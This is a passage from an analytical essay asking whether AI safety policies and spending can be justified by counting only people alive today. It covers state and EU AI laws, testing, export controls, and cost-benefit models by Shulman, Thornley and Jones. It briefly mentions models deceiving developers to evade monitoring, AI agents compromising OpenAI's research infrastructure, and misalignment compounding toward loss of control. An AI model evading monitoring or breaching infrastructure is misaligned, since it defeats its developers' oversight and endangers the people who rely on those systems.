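The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts their number at about five to eight. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

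New York's RAISE Act began with a higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's figure of more than fifty people and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

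Both legislatures gave their reasons in the opening sections of their bills. California's sixteen findings cover innovation, consumer protection, public trust and public safety, and list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers. None mentions extinction or future generations. The most forward-looking finding is that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later and require another law. New York's ten findings are much the same.

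Fifty people are about one in every 160 million alive, so a legislator could vote for either bill while dismissing the risk of human extinction. Harm on this scale is also much more likely than extinction, and likely to come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by then.

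The forecast and the statutes cover slightly different events. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Such an error might kill hundreds of people without meeting California's definition, if nobody had lost control of the model and it had done nothing resembling a crime.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce their risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines systemic risk through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. One death is enough to make an incident serious. Since August 2026 the European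 Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. These duties protect Europeans now, including from harms far too small to be a longtermist priority.

### Testing, reporting and security

Testing before release is meant to catch dangerous abilities before the public can use them, so any harm it prevents would probably have come within months or a few years. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. But in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.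 This makes it hard to know which harms officials are looking for or what would make them object to a release.

Incident reporting has a less obvious connection to extinction, because it can help prevent extinction only if smaller incidents come first and people learn from them. California's law covers some of these smaller incidents. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

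In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Someone concerned with the next ten years would want to hear about such an incident because the next one might cause a blackout, and a longtermist would mainly because it could warn of something worse.

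Security rules aim to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A thief can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. California requires large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against today's AI agents, though their protection for weights in particular may be better. A theft puts the same people at risk as the model itself does, and the harm could follow within weeks.

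When the United States imposed export controls on advanced chips sold to China in October 2022, its Commerce Department cited military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Those harms would fall on soldiers and civilians in a war, or on Chinese citizens under surveillance, within years or a few decades. On 12 June 2026 the American government applied export controls to AI models themselves, suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

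It isn't clear that a longtermist should support chip controls, which might give careful developers more time or might make the competition between the two countries more reckless. Someone who cares only about the next hundred years faces the same uncertainty. Two people with identical values could continue to disagree about the controls because they expect different effects.

### Human control, research and a ban

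The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Its central principle, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

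Burnham was responding to a warning about AI systems that companies are building now. It came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In a letter dated 29 November, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute's directors told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

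Other British politicians have argued for action in similar terms. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, appealed to the next generation but not to later ones, as the title of LBC's *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks ‘early enough’* shows. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty after Coxon's warning. In a letter quoted by AJ Bell, he noted that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of marketing hype, and concluded that "either way, governments must now step in".

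Public funding of alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, addresses the problem in the institute's letter. In 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million. Research takes time to produce results, so its value to people who care only about the near future depends on when AI becomes dangerous. A grant awarded in 2026 might produce a useful method in 2032. Somebody who looked only ten years ahead would find that valuable if the most dangerous systems arrived in 2035, but would see a cost and hardly any benefit if they arrived in 2050.

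The most demanding proposal is a ban. Imagining the Digital Future's January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Its author thinks that humanity is more likely than not to lose all its power and go extinct, perhaps quickly, and that other measures could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The statement cites economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and threats to national security as well as extinction. It notes that leading companies hope to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

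A ban also has the largest downsides for living people, who would have to wait for whatever medicines and wealth superintelligence might bring. Whether it benefits them overall depends on how long it lasts and how large the risk is. Someone who supports a ban could oppose it if they considered only the nearer future. The same could happen with alignment research if dangerous AI is still a long way off.

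### Three planners

The table compares three hypothetical planners who accept the same forecasts. One counts only events in the next 10 years, another counts events in the next 100, and the third sets no limit. "Yes" means the planner has a reason to support the measure, though the costs might still outweigh it.

| Measure | Main harm it targets | 10 years | 100 years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
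| Testing before release | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Repeated accidents, missed warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Theft and misuse of models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls | Military use by rivals, repression | Yes | Depends on their effect on competition | Depends on their effect on competition |
| California and New York laws | Incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
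| EU duties for general-purpose models | Harm to health, safety, rights and society | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US access framework | Not public in detail | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public alignment research | AI that defies its developers' intentions | Only if dangerous AI comes soon | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Extinction, loss of power and liberty | Depends on the benefits lost | Depends on the benefits lost | Yes, if the ban can end |

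If a planner with no time limit has a reason to support a measure in the table, so does a planner who looks only a century ahead. The claim that these policies concern lives within a century therefore holds up well.

Planning for 10 years differs more from planning for 100 than planning for 100 does from longtermism. If AI progress is rapid, extending the horizon from 10 years to 100 raises the risk a planner considers from about 2% to 10%. Looking beyond 100 years may add little further risk, though it makes extinction count for far more.

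The ten measures are prominent ones that governments have adopted or that campaigners and politicians are pressing for, so they are far from a random sample. Most are from the United States, Britain and the European Union, and none are from China. Several overlap, since the EU Act and the American state laws both contain rules on testing, reporting and security, so the ten rows provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. The list also leaves out proposals that few governments are considering, such as refuges for survivors, protections for digital minds and rules for settling space. Including those would make the two outlooks appear to differ more.

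Official reasons are also an uncertain guide to motives. A longtermist who drafted a bill would probably write about public safety too, because voters and legislators care about it. The findings in SB 53 show that a legislature could justify the law without mentioning future generations, but not whether anyone would have proposed it if longtermists had not spent years studying the problem.

### How strict a law is and how long it lasts

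People can support SB 53 and still disagree about how strict AI law should be. The law requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe how they respond when a model reaches them. Because it doesn't set a maximum level of risk, a company that accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that accepted a 0.001% chance could both comply if they published and followed their frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to face the law's full requirements. Someone who thinks trillions of lives are at stake would probably want a stricter law.

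Partial restrictions may also achieve less than they seem to. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power it gave to one type of training on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased training on other models made up about 85% of the drop. A government that wanted to slow AI down, and not just make one model safer, would have to consider where the spare computing power would go.

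Both states' statutes also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk. A federal government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove, while staying within laws it had written, would not count. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Living people would suffer under such a regime, so anyone has a reason to prevent it, but a longtermist has a much stronger reason than others to care whether it lasts for 30 years or forever.

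Rules intended to protect people now can last a long time too. The United States Constitution took effect in 1789, and Americans still live under it. AI companies have begun to write constitutions that describe the values and behaviour they want their models to have. If models build their successors, choices in those documents could shape systems built long after the documents were written. Mistakes could also carry over, and Anthropic warns that the occasional misalignment in today's models might compound over generations, growing more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

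Some proposals are easier to revise than others. California must check every year whether its definitions of advanced models and their developers are out of date. But Burnham's principle is that humans must *always* keep control, and a worldwide ban could last indefinitely if countries never agreed on when to lift it. A planner who ignores effects more than 100 years away has no reason to care whether people in 2200 will be able to change these rules. A longtermist does, and might refuse to support a treaty that has no procedure for amending it, even if it would do exactly what she wanted over the next century.

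## What a government should spend if only living people count

Legislators can support testing AI models without working out exactly how much safety is worth, but a finance minister has to decide how much to spend on it. The standard method is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's benefits, in money terms, with its costs. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used it in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to assess spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They concluded that the United States should spend far more on preventing all three "even if future generations do not matter at all".

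Others had made similar arguments. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge Richard Posner used the value of life to argue for spending on catastrophic risks. In 2015 the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that the case for confronting such threats need not rely on benefits in the far future. Shulman and Thornley credit both and add a list of measures with their costs.

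### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to save an average of one life, so the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million. This figure doesn't measure what any one of them would pay to escape certain death.

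Researchers estimate the figure from surveys or from behavior, such as how much people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or how much extra employers must pay workers to service nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Its current figure is $14.2 million.

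### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade.

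They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Since the world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. An American's risk of dying in one over the decade is therefore about 1.03%, or roughly 1% after allowing for people who die of something else first. They estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

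Shulman and Thornley then list measures that the American government could take. These include prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, the expected number of American lives saved is

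0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 183,000

Shulman and Thornley round down at one step and get 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade but the benefit comes only at the end. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years roughly halves the benefit, to $646 billion.

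Some of this benefit would go to children born during the decade. Using population projections, Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, still more than the package costs. Per American, the government would spend about $1,200, and living people would gain about $1,570 worth of safety.

These inputs are deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think that a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and they also try the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 and a 3% discount rate. The ratio of benefits to costs rises with each change:

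| Inputs | Benefit for each dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Risk cut by 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $1.6 |
| Risk cut by 0.5 points instead | $8 |
| $11.8 million per life as well | $14 |
| 3% discount rate as well | $20 |

Counting only Americans alive today lowers the last figure to about $16. The change from 0.1 to 0.5 points matters most and has the least evidence to support it.

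### How much the package would reduce the risk

The benefit depends on how much the package reduces the risk, so the 17% figure is not used in the calculation. It shows only that there is enough risk for the package to reduce. To defend a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in all the ways that we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, and call this "a low bar".

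A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems modest for $400 billion. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. These fractions make the cuts easier to picture, but they aren't evidence that the spending would achieve them. With the unfavourable inputs, the package breaks even for living Americans at a cut of about 0.08 points, so the conclusion has little room for error unless the other inputs are more favourable.

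The risk may also be lower than 17% by their own definition. Ord's figure for AI covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which could include AI taking control permanently while leaving most people alive. The figure for nuclear war assumes that a full-scale war would kill five billion people, mostly through famine. Shulman himself expects fewer deaths than the study behind that assumption estimated, though still billions on average.

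The argument for spending on pandemics is safer because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would be worth their cost if they prevented about one in five.

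### AI's share of the package

Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the package's itemised cost of $319.6 billion. At most $10 billion, or about 3%, goes to AI safety and governance, although AI contributes more than half of the risk. Someone could therefore accept the whole calculation and learn little about AI, because the pandemic measures might produce nearly all of the package's benefit.

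The AI measures pass a cost-benefit test more easily on their own. Each 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the decade's risk is worth $517 billion to living Americans, so spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about one chance in 50,000. In their case for strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut the risk by one part in 100,000. If the deaths would otherwise come in ten years, that reduction is worth about $5 billion to living Americans. The assumption behind longtermists' very large estimates would therefore also justify the spending for a government that ignored future people.

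The effect of AI safety spending is still an assumption, and AI has no equivalent of the Covid figures. AI safety is cheap enough that a very small effect would justify it, but nobody has measured whether a given grant has even that effect. A government could also spend the money badly, or speed up dangerous research by accident.

Ord made a related objection to a draft of the chapter. Governments can buy a package in pieces, and an average return just above the threshold probably means that some pieces fall below it. He expected a package in which every piece passed the test to be noticeably smaller than $400 billion. Thornley answered that he and Shulman had chosen conservative inputs throughout, and that each measure might pass with more reasonable ones. He then added the more favourable estimates to the chapter.

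### From dangerous jobs to the death of everyone

The $7 million figure comes mostly from workers who accept slightly riskier jobs, but it seems reasonable to apply it to a catastrophe that could kill billions, because the change in each person's risk is ordinary. Cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers an American's own risk by about 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, or about half of 1 in 10,000 each year. Studies often use changes of around 1 in 10,000. An American who thinks only of her own survival has no obvious reason to pay less for the same reduction in risk when the danger is a pandemic rather than an accident at work.

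A global catastrophe does differ from a job hazard in that everyone faces the danger together. A roofer who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects his family to outlive him, and part of the money is for them. In a global catastrophe they would probably die too. He might pay more to prevent that, and wage studies can't show how much more. Shulman and Thornley suggest, by analogy rather than measurement, that the right value is higher. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the British Treasury have both recommended valuing the prevention of cancer deaths above that of accidental deaths, and Shulman and Thornley reason that nuclear winter, like cancer, would be a worse way to die.

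Health economists often value years of life instead of lives, which makes the package look worse. At $100,000 for a year in good health, Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit of about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. Counting only people already alive would lower the benefit to roughly $330 billion, which is less than the cost. The benefit would exceed the cost if the package cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

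Smaller countries also get less from paying alone. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and that its government values a statistical life at about a fifth as much, so its benefit would be about 25 times smaller. Even with the inputs that give America $20 for each dollar, Britain would get back only about 80 cents. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost. On their conservative inputs, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but a good purchase for a coalition. Ord replied that such agreements are hard to reach, and that relying on them weakens the claim that cost-benefit analysis is enough.

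The American government has also become less willing to use the method. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives its clean air rules save by reducing fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency argued that its earlier figures had conveyed too much certainty and said it would consider other techniques (Arnold & Porter, *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the valuation of health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that abandoning it would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". An agency that finds deaths from air pollution too uncertain to value, after scientists have studied them for decades, is unlikely to accept a 0.1-point reduction that rests on imagined worlds.

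### Jones's model for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger comes within a decade, that is more than 10% of GDP each year. But this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and no programme is certain to do that.

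Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The chance of disaster is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is the share of income spent on safety, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove, and α sets how quickly it does so. The exponential term means that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person should keep spending until the consumption she gives up is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival. She gives no weight to future generations.

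In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% a year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little.

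These percentages look too high, given the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of national income. In the model, a life saved in ten years is worth about 120 years of income per head, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of income. The equations in the March 2025 version seem to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Correcting this makes the best amount zero in Jones's main case, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

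A higher risk would again justify large spending. If the risk over ten years is 5% and Jones's other inputs are unchanged, the corrected answer is about 8% of GDP a year. Many experts would consider that risk too high, though 5% was the median estimate for the next century among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. So a country that counts only living people might reasonably spend nothing or about 8% of GDP, depending on the risk and on what the money can achieve.

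Jones disagrees with Shulman and Thornley most about how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut it by at least 0.1 percentage points, while in Jones's main case the same sum would cut it by less than 0.005 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because Jones considers only AI, whereas Shulman and Thornley consider three dangers. The rest comes from their different guesses about how well safety spending works. Better evidence on this would change the recommended budget more than any more precise estimate of the value of a life.

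Another economic model, in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the low end of expert estimates of the risk. But the model assumes that the spending eliminates the danger completely, and that the planner looks ahead forever and discounts the future at 3% a year. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what safety could be worth, and it includes the value of safety to people not yet born.

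### What governments spend now

Actual budgets are much smaller. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main body for testing AI models, $10 million in its last full budget, or about three cents per American, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI, spread over ten years, is $1 billion a year, a hundred times as much. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) article on Jones's work.

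The government has proposed raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, says the purpose is to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of the money would go to safety. Congress had not settled the budget as of November 2026. On the conservative figures above, the extra $17 million would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 1 in 30 million.

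Britain is smaller but spends more. In October 2026 it announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect them (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If we value a British life at £2 million, as Ord does, and discount at 7%, the institute's extra money would have to lower the risk by about one chance in 300,000 to be worth spending.

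CAISI and the institute account for only part of what their governments spend on AI safety. Other agencies pay for research, and AI companies have their own safety teams. Even so, a government that took the cost-benefit test seriously could justify stopping at these amounts only if it believed that more money would do almost nothing.

### Spending without a limit

If future people count as much as living ones, a government has reason to spend far more. Shulman and Thornley call a policy strongly longtermist if it treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that such a policy goes too far because it would justify imposing extreme burdens on people now for tiny reductions in existential risk, a problem that Posner and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already noticed.

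In Shulman and Thornley's examples, a government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small chance of causing a catastrophe. It could build underground colonies whose residents never had contact with the outside world, so that they could rebuild civilisation if everyone else died. To pay for this, it could raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people missed out on cures for their diseases. Voters would not keep such a government in office, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable".

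Cost-benefit analysis limits what a government should spend on safety, because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own. Shulman and Thornley claim that spending up to this limit would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. One reason is that the most effective measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and better laboratory security, also save living people at low cost, so a government that cared only about the living would already fund them.

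The other reason is that each safety measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point. Once the government has paid for one, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

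Shulman and Thornley allow that a longtermist government would spend differently in some ways. It would build refuges for survivors, which do little for most people now alive. It would also give nuclear war less priority relative to AI and pandemics. Ord gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one, because humanity would probably recover. With the same budget, a longtermist government would move money from preventing nuclear war to AI safety even after the most cost-effective AI projects had been funded.

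The size of the remaining difference depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Jones's model, corrected as above and with a 5% risk, gives these results when future people count too. The middle row adds one future generation the size of the present population, as Jones does in one of his cases. The last row adds 12,500 future people for every living person, which is Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate.

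| Who counts | Share of GDP spent each year | Share of avoidable risk removed | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8% | 44% | 3.9% |
| People alive now and one future generation | 22% | 79% | 3.0% |
| People alive now and 12,500 times as many later | 91% | almost 100% | 2.5% |

The last row shows the overshoot, since Americans would have to live on less than a tenth of their income for ten years. But the policy for living people removes less than half of the avoidable risk. Counting one more generation closes most of the gap, and many people who reject longtermism would want the government to do that for their grandchildren's sake.

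If each dollar removed risk twenty times as fast, the policy for living people would cost less than 3% of GDP and remove about 97% of the avoidable risk. Shulman and Thornley's claim would then be right. So the two outlooks recommend similar amounts of safety if it is cheap and very different amounts if it is expensive. A longtermist still has reason to care about the remaining 3% of avoidable risk. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, even a hundredth of a percentage point of extinction risk amounts to ten billion lives.

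### Ord's reply

Ord agreed that concern for living people justifies much more spending than governments now provide, but he rejected the charge that longtermism calls for too much. He argued that many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice. Someone might see humanity as a partnership across some 10,000 generations and not want hers to be the one that breaks it. That gives her a reason to sacrifice more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support, but not to give up nine-tenths of her income.

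Believing that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, doesn't require such sacrifices either. Most people think that where a person is born doesn't affect how much they matter, yet few conclude that governments should impoverish their own citizens to help foreigners. There can be limits on what a state may force some people to give up for others. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed increasing spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps eventually to 1%. Jones's uncorrected average for people who care only about themselves was eight times that 1%.

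Thornley replied that he and Shulman were criticising only the best-known longtermist argument, which depends on the enormous number of future lives. Views with built-in limits may avoid overshooting, but they do not specify how much risk a measure must remove for each billion dollars it costs. Thornley thinks governments need such a threshold, which cost-benefit analysis provides.

Ord also doubted that the method would persuade many people. It has some influence on civil servants who must apply a cost-effectiveness test to routine decisions, but he thought it bores voters and politicians and repels some of them. He noted that people admire leaders who see a moral cause before the public does, as some did in ending slavery, and he saw nothing undemocratic in asking politicians to act for future generations. Thornley accepted that campaigners could use such appeals to win support for measures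 that pass the test. But he still thought a government would be wrong to impose heavy costs that its citizens were unwilling to bear, even to protect a very large number of future people.

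## Whether AI safety beats other causes when future people are left out

A government can justify a safety measure if it saves citizens' lives for less than they would pay, an amount the US Department of Transportation now puts at $14.2 million a life. A donor faces a harder test because she can spend her money anywhere in the world, so AI safety has to beat the best alternative. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that between 2022 and 2024 the programmes it recommends saved a life for every $3,500 to $5,500 it directed to them. These programmes provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin A supplements and cash for parents who have their babies vaccinated. At $4,500 a life, the middle of that range, the donor's standard is about 3,000 times as strict as the government's.

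If $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by one part in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, it saves an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each. That is a bargain for the American government, but a donor who counts only living people should turn it down, because bed nets at $5,500 a life would save more than twice as many. To match $4,500 a life, the $1 billion would have to cut the risk by one part in 36,000.

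### Alexander's sum and Lifland's estimates

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander calculated that if only living people count, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves about 7,000 lives in expectation. Charities like those GiveWell recommends could save that many for $30 million. A longtermist would pay far more for the same cut. Alexander doubted that this difference would ever matter in practice, because nobody can reliably calculate such small changes in risk and $30 million could probably buy a much larger cut.

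Lifland wasn't so sure about the second point. Paying $30 million to cut the risk by one in a million is the same rate as paying $3 billion to cut it by 0.01 percentage points. A proposed fund for existential risk hoped to achieve the larger cut for between $100 million and $1 billion, so its upper figure was only three times better than Alexander's price. Lifland thought an error of that size was quite possible. He also pointed out that people have to make decisions about even smaller effects, such as a day's work by an average AI safety researcher, which presumably changes the risk by much less than one in a million.

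In August 2022 Lifland compared the main causes while counting only current lives. For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He guessed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, and he took Ord's figure of 10% for the risk itself:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 1% × 10%) = $375 per life

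| Cause | Cost per life saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 for an equivalent benefit | Ten times as effective as global health |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | A published estimate gave $104,000, which Lifland thought far too cautious |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills five billion |
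| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

By this estimate, AI safety was twelve times as cost-effective as global health. Lifland didn't think this proved Alexander right, because he thought estimates this rough could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. For example, he couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours had meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. The second reading would have cut the cost to $37.50. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of the money for the largest AI safety funder, responded that being "merely 4-20X better" without future people was not a decisive advantage.

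### What another dollar buys in 2026

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that donors would eventually spend tens or hundreds of billions. New donations would then do perhaps 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion. By his figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point was more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. He thought the first point might cost only $10 billion, making it over twenty times as cost-effective as the charities. The next might cost more than $100 billion, which would remove most of that advantage.

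Spending has risen quickly since then. Coefficient Giving, the funder that Moskovitz and Tuna support, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The rough figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) for all the funders it lists add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

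Todd's guess was that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. If we assume that the 80,000 Hours estimate described a field spending $50 million a year, which was the top of Ord's range for 2020, an extra $100 million would have tripled the budget. Now it would add about 6%. Keeping Lifland's other inputs the same, the cost per life becomes:

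| Yearly spending before the extra $100 million | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| $50 million (around 2020) | $375 |
| $550 million (2025) | $2,500 |
| $1.8 billion (2026) | $7,600 |

At this year's level of spending, AI safety does worse than all four of GiveWell's programmes. But the table still assumes 30 years of spending. If the most dangerous systems arrive within ten years, donors would pay for only ten years. The last figure would then fall to about $2,500, provided the money achieved as much in the shorter time. A donor who counts only living people can't confidently rank either cause above the other using these numbers.

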